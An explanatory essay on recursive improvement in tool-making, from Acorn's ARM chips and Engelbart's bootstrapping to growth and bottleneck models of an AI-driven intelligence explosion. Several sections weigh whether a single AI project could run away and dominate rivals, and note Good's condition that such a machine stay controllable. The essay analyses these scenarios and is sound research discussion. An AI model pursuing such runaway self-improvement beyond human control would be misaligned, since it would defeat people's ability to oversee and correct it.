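# Recursive improvement in tool-making: how better design tools, compilers and cheaper technology speed up further progress

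## What it means for tools to improve tool-making

People use some tools to make better versions of the same tools. Engineers design new computers on existing computers, and programmers write new programming software with existing software. This process interests economists because each improvement might bring the next one sooner, and AI researchers because AI systems now help to build AI systems.

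The British computer maker Acorn went through one such round in the 1980s. In 1983 it decided to design its own processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. The engineer Sophie Wilson wrote a simulation of the planned processor on a BBC Micro, Acorn's existing home computer. *History of the Development* records that Acorn designed and tested the supporting chips for video, memory and input on another simulator. The Centre for Computing History's *First ARM processor powered up* recounts that the first processors, the ARM1, came back from the factory on 26 April 1985, after 18 months of development, and were running two hours later. Acorn then attached an ARM1 to a BBC Micro, where it ran the simulations used to finish the supporting chips and sped up the computer-aided design software the engineers were using to develop its successor, the ARM2. The ARM2 appeared in late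 1986, running at 8 megahertz against the ARM1's 6. It also had circuits for multiplication, which the ARM1 had to do in software.

The faster computer explains only part of this. The engineers had also designed the ARM1 and written programs for it, so they knew where its instruction set fell short. An outside company, VLSI Technology, did the manufacturing. Nearly every case mixes better tools, human learning and outside help, which makes it hard to measure how much the tools contributed.

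### Saving effort and feeding back

In a tool-making loop, a tool helps make a better tool, which people then use to make the next one. Many excellent tools play little or no part in such a loop.

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart described both cases in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He imagined an architect using a computer to design a building and check whether sun glare from a window would blind drivers. The computer helps the architect work faster and better, but the building doesn't improve the computer. Engelbart chose computer programmers as the first users for his own research programme because his researchers would spend much of their time programming, so any aid to programming would help them make the next aid faster. They would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". He proposed giving groups of four to six people the job of becoming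 better at their job, and described this as "lifting itself by the bootstraps", so the idea became known as bootstrapping. He complained that most people who thought about computers as aids to the mind saw only a "one-pass improvement" and missed that each improvement could help produce the next.

The economist Robin Hanson later put the same idea more generally in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts by him and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposes that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Some of these relations form circles, often through several kinds of tool. Hanson expects a set of tools to improve together fastest when they form a short circle and every link is strong.

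The strength of the links matters more than the tool's overall usefulness. A spreadsheet may make an accountant ten times as fast and still do almost nothing for the people who write spreadsheet programs. The discussion around Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* calls the part that counts "reinvestable improvement" and excludes office work from it. This is a little too strict, since accountants pay for spreadsheets and the money can fund the next version, but this link is longer and weaker than the one in Acorn's workshop.

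### Three channels

Improvement can travel round a loop by three channels, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One channel is better tools for designing physical things. In computing, this means electronic design automation (EDA), software that simulates, lays out and checks chips before anyone makes them. Faster chips run this software faster, so engineers can handle larger designs.

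Better software tools also speed up tool-making. A compiler, the program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run, helps programmers write other programs, including the next compiler. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, gives a more recent example. To train a neural network, a computer must work out how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive the mathematics for this by hand for each family of networks, which was slow and led to mistakes. The software package Theano and its successors automated this step, which allowed far more people to do the research.

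The third channel is falling prices. When a tool gets cheaper, more people buy it, which pays for further development, and some of the new users are inventors. Before Acorn's engineers began designing their own processor, they visited the Western Design Center, a small American chip company, where they watched high-school students laying out chips on Apple II home computers. At another firm they found a team of more than a dozen working on the eighth revision of a processor that still had bugs. The students impressed them more, and the visit helped persuade Acorn that it could design a processor itself, so cheap computers had helped bring a new company into processor design. This channel depends on markets and people's decisions, so it is slower than the other two and much harder to trace.

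### Four kinds of growth

None of this implies that progress speeds up. Kinds of growth differ in whether the percentage rate falls, stays constant or rises, though people often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". An example with small numbers shows the difference.

| Kind of growth | Value at the start and after each year | Percentage growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Falls: 100, 50, 33, 25 |
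| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Stays at 100 |
| Super-exponential | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 | Rises: 100, 200, 300, 400 |
| Singular | 1, 2, then no finite value | Rises without limit before the end of year two |

Singular growth is the extreme form of super-exponential growth. In the example, the first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The value is 4 after a year and a half and 8 after a year and nine months, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the second year ends. No real quantity becomes infinite, so when a model produces such a curve, some limit that the model leaves out must take effect first, though the quantity may grow a great deal before then. The super-exponential series in the table, by contrast, has a finite value at every date.

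A loop can produce any of these patterns, and it can also slow down. Suppose each new design tool doubles the speed at which engineers work, but the next tool takes three times as much work to design. If one round takes 12 months, the next takes 18 and the one after that 27. Progress slows even though each tool makes engineers faster. If the work only doubled each time, every round would take 12 months and growth would be exponential. The rounds shorten only if the speed of work rises faster than the amount of work, a condition that growth models make exact.

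The rising amount of work in this example is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last because people find the easy ones first. An approach, such as shrinking the parts of a chip, may also stop yielding improvements altogether, and further progress then depends on someone finding a new approach.

Steps or inputs that the tools do not improve also limit how fast the whole loop can run. If a chip takes six months to design and four to manufacture, software that did all the design work instantly would still leave four months of manufacturing, so each round would be only two and a half times as fast. AI Prospects similarly argues that relaxing one bottleneck in AI research brings an incremental gain, while removing all of them would bring a revolution.

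Progress also depends on generation time, the time from using a tool to having its improved successor in use. Acorn needed about a year and a half to get from a working ARM1 to the ARM2. Short generation times can make up for small gains. A tool that improves by 10 per cent every month is about 300 times as good after five years, far ahead of one that doubles once in that time.

Engelbart's own laboratory had a short feedback loop, a skilled team and a leader who understood the idea deeply. In 1968 it showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argues that the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argues in *Engelbart: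 Insufficiently Recursive* (2008) that the mouse raised productivity without much raising people's ability to produce further gains. The two explanations are compatible, but Hanson's implies that a small group with a brilliant AI tool will also stall, while Yudkowsky's suggests that it might not if the tool did most of the inventing itself.

### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's curve

The idea of a tool that does the inventing is about as old as Engelbart's report. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the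 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition.

Good's argument establishes a loop, provided that someone builds the first machine, but it doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". A machine may need a year to design a better one, and its successor may need two because its problem is harder. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast the difficulty rises, and Good had no estimate of that.

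The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that the historical record shows technological progress accelerating. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) holds that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, as when computers help design new computers. Elsewhere Kurzweil writes that people designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, designers chose some high-level features and computers worked out twelve levels of detail below them. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This growth is super-exponential. Although Kurzweil often uses the word "singularity", he says the growth rates stay finite,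 so the growth is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model in which better computers help people learn more about building computers, and that knowledge improves computers in proportion. Although he is the best-known believer in accelerating progress, this loop alone produces only ordinary exponential growth in his model. To match the rising growth rate in his data, he has to add exponentially growing spending on computing. He regards this spending as a feedback too, since cheaper computing attracts more money, but the model just assumes that spending grows. The model also has no diminishing returns, because a given amount of new knowledge always adds the same amount of computing power.

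### The three AI loops

Writers on AI now usually split Good's single loop into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three routes by which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better programs and methods for training AI. In the chip-design loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build chip factories and make more chips. The last two loops improve AI through compute, meaning the hardware and processing that AI research and AI systems use.

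| Loop | Main delay in each round | Rough odds that the loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The odds are Forethought's judgements, and they assume that AI has taken over all the relevant work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. The faster loops are less likely to accelerate. The software loop has the shortest generation time and will probably be the first that AI can run without people, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have the data on it, but its odds of accelerating are only even. Chip production is the slowest to start but looks the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any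 improvement in their design would add to that growth.

An intelligence explosion here means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A jump in speed alone does not show that one has begun. Forethought expects progress to speed up when AI first takes over a feedback loop, but if the loop is weak, progress then slows again.

AI research today is also some way from Good's picture of one machine designing the next. AI Prospects describes many specialised tools that each remove some routine work, with people choosing among them and connecting them. The research still needs people, and the tools do not multiply them, just as at Acorn. How much this matters depends on the tool share, which measures how strongly research output depends on the tools being improved rather than on people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Design software and compilers left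 much of the work to people, and AI is the first tool that might take over nearly all of it.

Loops of this kind have run in computing for decades without an explosion. Has any of them accelerated without a growing supply of people and money from outside? Would a tool share close to 1 change the answer?

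## Growth models: when each round of improvement speeds up the next

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave one of the first mathematical models of a loop in which AI does the research. Computing power had long doubled at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law, and people did the work behind each doubling. If AI systems running on the same computers took over that work, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, so the next doubling would take half as long. In a simple version from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings occur before the end of year four.

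Solomonoff's own version starts more slowly and includes spending on machines. With only human researchers, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years, and it grows faster as AI systems enlarge the research community. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to all human computer scientists, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because falling prices offset most of the cut.

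He did not expect infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. The weak point in his own equations, he wrote, was that nobody could be sure inventors would find the next radically new technology. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because they had kept finding such technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

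The model also leaves out rising difficulty. As Ord points out, Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital to keep going, and factories take time to bring a new generation of chips into production. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the acceleration would disappear.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumptions under which growth reaches infinity in a finite time. He began with a world in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. This suits independent advances. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit fits twice as many components into the same space, the gains multiply. He judged this model too optimistic in general, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. He therefore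 tried slower relations between knowledge and computing power, with computers producing the knowledge. Growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but it reaches infinity in a finite time if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. The square is a reasonable assumption, since the power of each computer and the number of computers might both rise in proportion to knowledge.

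Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered technology whose rate of improvement depends on some power of its current level. Any power above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but the closer the power is to 1, the later that date is, and the acceleration can be too slow for anyone to notice. If a technology starts out growing by 5 per cent a year and the power is 1.1, the model reaches infinity after 200 years, but the growth rate has only risen to 10 per cent after the first century. With a power of 1.01, reaching infinity takes 2,000 years.

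### Effort against difficulty

Most recent models of AI progress build in rising difficulty from the start. They use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In models of the software loop, A is usually efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of compute. E is the research effort at a given time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work and find it hard to divide up a problem. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as technology improves. Jones's version also has a constant for the productivity of each researcher,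 which disappears with a suitable choice of units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) E^λ. With a fixed research staff, the rate falls as A rises. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology then takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. To hold the growth rate steady, research effort must grow by 64 per cent every time technology doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. In the example, r is 1.4. Each doubling of the technology supplies 100 per cent more effort, but only 64 per cent more is needed to keep growth steady, so growth accelerates. Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time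 than the last. If the first takes a year, the level of technology in the model becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. Solomonoff's story is the extreme case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

At r = 1 the two forces balance and growth is exponential. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that below 1, diminishing returns dominate and progress fades over time. The 1.4 used here is only an illustration, though it lies within the range of 1.2 to 1.9 they cite for three fields of AI research.

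Automation would still matter if r were low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that it would soon be possible to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Having that many researchers would produce a jump in the speed of progress even if r were 0.8, but progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised in the fully automated equation, rather than for the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, his r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise.

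He also points out that this kind of model describes a growing number of AI workers whose ability stays the same, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". Real AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### When people still do part of the work

The condition r > 1 applies to a loop that runs without people. Acorn's engineers, like nearly everyone who has used tools to make better tools, did much of the work themselves. One extra assumption extends the equation to such cases. Let research effort combine tools and people:

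E = A^s L^(1−s)

L is the number of human researchers and s is the tool share. At s = 0.3, doubling the quality of the tools raises research effort by 23 per cent, while doubling the staff raises it by 62 per cent. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = A^(λs−β) L^(λ(1−s))

If the number of people stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λs is greater than β. The tool share s must therefore exceed β/λ, which equals 1/r.

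The threshold tool share is about 0.71 for r = 1.4 and 0.5 for r = 2. If r is 1 or less, no tool share is high enough. The table keeps λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, with a fixed human staff.

| Tool share (s) | Time each doubling of technology takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% longer |
| 0.3 | 22% longer |
| 0.5 | 11% longer |
| 0.71 | The same |
| 0.9 | 9% shorter |
| 1 | 13% shorter |

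At s = 0.5, halfway to full automation, progress therefore still slows down unless someone hires more people, even though each improvement feeds into the next.

In practice, the research staff usually grows too. Suppose it grows by 4 per cent a year. With no feedback from tools, technology settles into growth of 5.6 per cent a year. A tool share of 0.3 raises this to 6.8 per cent, and a share of 0.5 to 9.3 per cent. The loop amplifies the growth that comes from hiring, but if hiring stops, growth slows in all three cases. A real loop can produce better tools in every round and steady exponential growth for decades without ever accelerating by itself. The growth curve alone can't show how much of the growth comes from the loop, because a weak loop with fast hiring can produce the same curve as a stronger loop with slow hiring.

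This also limits what we can prove about AI from history. Chan and colleagues note that better chips already run better chip-design tools, and suggest that AI may differ in how much the systems themselves contribute to the next generation, which means a higher s in the equation. If AI raised the tool share from 0.3 to 0.9, growth would accelerate under the same λ and β that had produced decades of steady growth.

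However, the threshold depends on the formula for E's generous assumption that good enough tools can make up for any shortage of people. If some step takes a person a month no matter how good the tools are, or if experiments need compute that better software can't replace, a loop may stall even with a tool share well above 1/r.

### Loops that run in rounds

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each slightly better tool were used to build its successor the moment it existed, but real improvement loops run in rounds. Ord compares them to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough. Rounds of AI development can take months or years, and continuous equations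 are badly inaccurate for steps that long.

Take a technology that starts at 1 and whose speed of improvement equals its own square. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after exactly one unit of time, say a year. Now apply the same rule once a year:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

The technology goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. When the continuous version becomes infinite, the version with yearly rounds has reached 2. Its growth is still super-exponential, at 100 per cent in the first year, 200 in the second, 600 in the third and 4,200 in the fourth. But it never reaches infinity, because by any date it has gone through a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. The same is true of any rule, however steep, as long as the rounds never get shorter than some minimum length.

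In the year the technology grows from 42 to 1,806, it doubles more than five times, or about once every 67 days. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero in later years, while the generation time stays at one year. Ord argues for tracking generation time rather than doubling time, and proves that growth is singular only if a loop meets two conditions.

One condition is that the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, meet this condition because they total two years. If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. The other condition, that the technology eventually passes every fixed level, is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount in each round is enough, and even some shrinking amounts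 will do.

Growth is singular only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the technology grows without limit over those rounds. Whether this happens depends mostly on how fast the rounds shrink. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the technology by 2 to the power of its current level. The technology level becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to the technology, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years and the growth is singular.

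Solomonoff's story meets both conditions, since each doubling is a round and each takes half as long as the last. It no longer meets them if rounds have a minimum length. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the minimum they would be infinitely fast. From then on their growth is very fast but only exponential, at sixteenfold a year.

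Ord thinks that rounds of improvement in real loops have a minimum length. Designing a successor to the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and finding a better way to train an AI model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start at the exponential rate that human research can sustain, then become super-exponential as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as the technology nears some limit.

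In 2003, Moravec found that even in a continuous equation, technology can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time, for instance if its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology. But continuous equations produce such growth only under a narrow range of assumptions. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, technology again reaches infinity in a finite time. In loops with rounds of fixed length, growth is normally faster than exponential but always finite when improvement rises more than in proportion to the technology.

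This objection weakens the case for an intelligence explosion only by ruling out infinite growth, which few modellers believed in anyway. It doesn't change the threshold for acceleration, so with r above 1 and rounds of fixed length, the percentage gain per round still rises. Growth also doesn't have to become infinite to be dangerous. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

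How fast an ordinary exponential grows also depends on its generation time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not keep going without them. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 immediate ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast for the same gain per round.

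### One project or a whole economy

The main question in Yudkowsky's paper is how much an AI gains by reinvesting its abilities in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for its own thinking. One of his illustrations is a calculation like Solomonoff's. If computing speed doubles in 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the computers they improve, the next doublings take 9 months and then 4.5, and speed reaches infinity 36 months after the start. He does not trust the numbers, only the conclusion that faster engineers should improve chips sooner, because chips improve through engineers' work.

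Yudkowsky recalls asking Ray Kurzweil why a chart of future computing power kept to the usual pace of Moore's law even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this treats the trend as a law of nature that holds no matter who does the research. A mind a million times as fast as a person's could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why its next computer should still take 18 months. For progress to continue at the old pace, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AI took over the research.

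This argument is persuasive for research that consists mostly of thinking, but weaker where researchers have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He also no longer expects chip speeds to matter much. Building new factories is slow, so he expects an AI to improve its own algorithms first, or to spread onto hardware that already exists.

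Robin Hanson also expects machines to speed up growth enormously. He models an economy of software copies of human brains, which he thinks could double in size in between a month and a year, compared with roughly 15 years at the time of Yudkowsky's paper. But he doubts that a single project could race ahead of everyone else. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool that keeps its improved tools to itself and uses them only to make better tools, until it can expand into most industries and dominate them. He objects that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, only three in history have been large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate much.

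Hanson gives the same reason as he does for the failure of Engelbart's laboratory, that a small team cannot supply all the insights it needs. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. He still held this position after Yudkowsky's paper. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead.

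Yudkowsky argues that whether one project can pull ahead depends on how easily improvements spread. The country with the most knowledge doesn't leave all others behind, because knowledge crosses borders. China could cheaply import what others had already worked out, so it was growing by about 8 per cent a year while Australia was growing by about 3. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because improvements in human genes never reached the chimpanzees. Similarly, one AI project would be more likely to pull ahead if there were a few secretive projects with incompatible designs than if there were many similar projects that traded their improvements.

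Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about method. Hanson wants to extend measured trends, and warns against inventing abstractions for a distant future before they have proved useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky objects that a trend holds only while its causes stay the same, and that everyone seems to pick a different trend. Kurzweil, for example, compares the arrival of advanced AI to Moore's law, while Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky admits that his own approach yields only vague, qualitative predictions. He also complains that Hanson's model includes more minds but not faster or better-designed ones. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't imply that it is negligible, since every model has to leave something out. The same defence applies to the growth equation, which in its usual form also includes only the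 number of AI workers.

The tool share helps narrow the disagreement. Suppose a project's own tools account for half of its research effort, and ideas, chips and data from elsewhere account for the rest. The project's s is then 0.5, and with r at 1.4 it won't accelerate on its own. The industry as a whole makes most of those inputs, so its tool share may be well above the 0.71 needed for acceleration. Hanson can then be right about the project while Yudkowsky is right that faster researchers bring faster progress. For one project to run away, it must accelerate, produce most of what it depends on, and keep its gains from leaking to rivals.

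### From conditions to measurements

These models can show which conditions lead to acceleration, but not whether any real loop meets them. The values of λ, β and s have to come from data, and the data depend on how progress is measured. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI progress can likewise show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. Efficiency is easier to measure, but gains in efficiency do not show how much cleverer the systems have become.

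A run of good results is also weak evidence about long-term growth. Suppose an AI system's measured ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. This growth is super-exponential, but it would not become singular even if the pattern continued for ever, and three months of data do not show how long it will continue. Ord accepts that returns above the threshold are evidence for an explosion and returns below it are evidence against one. He considers both kinds of evidence limited, because returns may change at levels of technology that nobody has reached. Close to the threshold, even good measurements may not settle whether progress will accelerate. An estimate of r = 1.1, with an error of 0.2 either way, is consistent with both a fully automated loop that accelerates and one that slows down.

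## Models of bottlenecks: compute, sequential work and links between industries

The growth equations let good tools make up for any shortage of people. Amdahl's law starts from the opposite assumption, that whatever a tool does not touch takes as long as before. It takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it can run only one step at a time. If a tool makes a fraction p of the work k times faster, then

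overall speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/k)

The denominator is the job's new duration as a share of its old one. A tool that works ten times as fast (k = 10) speeds up the whole job 1.8 times if it covers half of the work (p = 0.5), and 5.3 times if it covers nine-tenths (p = 0.9). Even an infinitely fast tool can't raise the speed-up above 1/(1−p), which is 2 for half of the work and 10 for nine-tenths. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the law to science. If AI did 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job would go only about 65 per cent faster.

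In a tool-making loop, the work that the tool doesn't cover limits progress more with every round. Suppose a design tool covers nine-tenths of the work, people do the rest, and the tool doubles in speed each round. The first doubling makes the whole job 82 per cent faster, but the sixth makes it only 12 per cent faster. By then the tool is 64 times as fast, but the job goes only 8.8 times as fast. A seventh doubling would raise this to 9.3, while extending the tool to half of the work that people still do would raise it to 15.4.

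Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed, but real jobs change when part of them becomes faster. An engineer whose simulations take almost no time can run thousands of them and build fewer prototypes. How much this helps depends on how well the faster activity can replace the slower one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore models AI's effect on research using the two quantities in Amdahl's law, the share of tasks AI does and how productive it is at them, and adds a third, how severe the bottlenecks are.

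### Can more thinking replace more computing?

AI research uses labour to think of ideas and compute to test them. To some extent, labour can save compute, since a careful researcher picks better experiments and learns more from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. A standard formula covers both cases:

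F = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

With equal weights, an exponent of −1 and compute fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to 2L/(1+L). One unit of labour gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.8, and a hundred give 1.98. Unlimited labour only doubles output. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.5 and L in place of k. Other elasticities give very different results with the same weights and compute.

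| Labour | Output at σ = 0.5 (complements) | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The growth model combined tools and people using the middle case, σ = 1. Complements always impose a ceiling on output, but it can be very high. Unlimited labour multiplies output by 16 at σ = 0.8 and by 512 at σ = 0.9. A loop with such a high ceiling could speed up a great deal before it stalled.

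Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation to work out when software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips once AI can replace human researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, the usual condition applies that returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1. At σ = 1, λ times the weight on labour must exceed β, so in the earlier example with r = 1.4, that weight must be above 0.71. If labour and compute are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

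To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so if compute and staff are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more compute per employee. For example, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use four times as much compute per employee at σ = 2 and the same amount at σ = 0.

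Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of 2.58 when they count all research compute alike, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when they instead count how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

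The estimates differ so much because the companies' training runs were growing at the same time. If experiments of any size can be useful, the companies were buying more and more research with their cheap compute. If only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful, the price of each one rose faster than wages, and the companies needed their extra compute just to keep testing ideas at the new scale. Better algorithms don't remove this problem, because they make experiments and the largest training runs cheaper by the same factor.

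The evidence for both estimates is weak. The analysis has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments. That estimate therefore depends on how staff numbers varied with wages and compute prices, and the staff numbers include people in operations and sales. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, a value at which labour and compute are weak complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their model explosive growth is plausible only above 1.

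The main open question is therefore how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some of the best ideas show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of training compute than when there is little. If researchers had tested it only on small models, they might have undervalued it.

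A one-off improvement in learning from small experiments would not remove the bottleneck. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the number would still be fixed. It would keep rising only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

### Tasks that still need people

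Besides compute, research tasks that AI can't do could also be a bottleneck. In the basic growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do.

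AI can improve in two ways. It can become more capable, which here means able to do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, which means getting more done per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Even if AI did its share of the tasks infinitely fast and all the people moved to the rest, research output would still have a ceiling. If no task can substitute for another, this is Amdahl's ceiling, so an AI that can do 90 per cent of the tasks raises output at most tenfold. Tadepalli's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times what people could do alone.

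An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over new tasks. If it takes over tasks too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit growth. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AI workers doesn't grow. In the model, some human work always remains, but growth can still accelerate forever if the human share of work shrinks fast enough.

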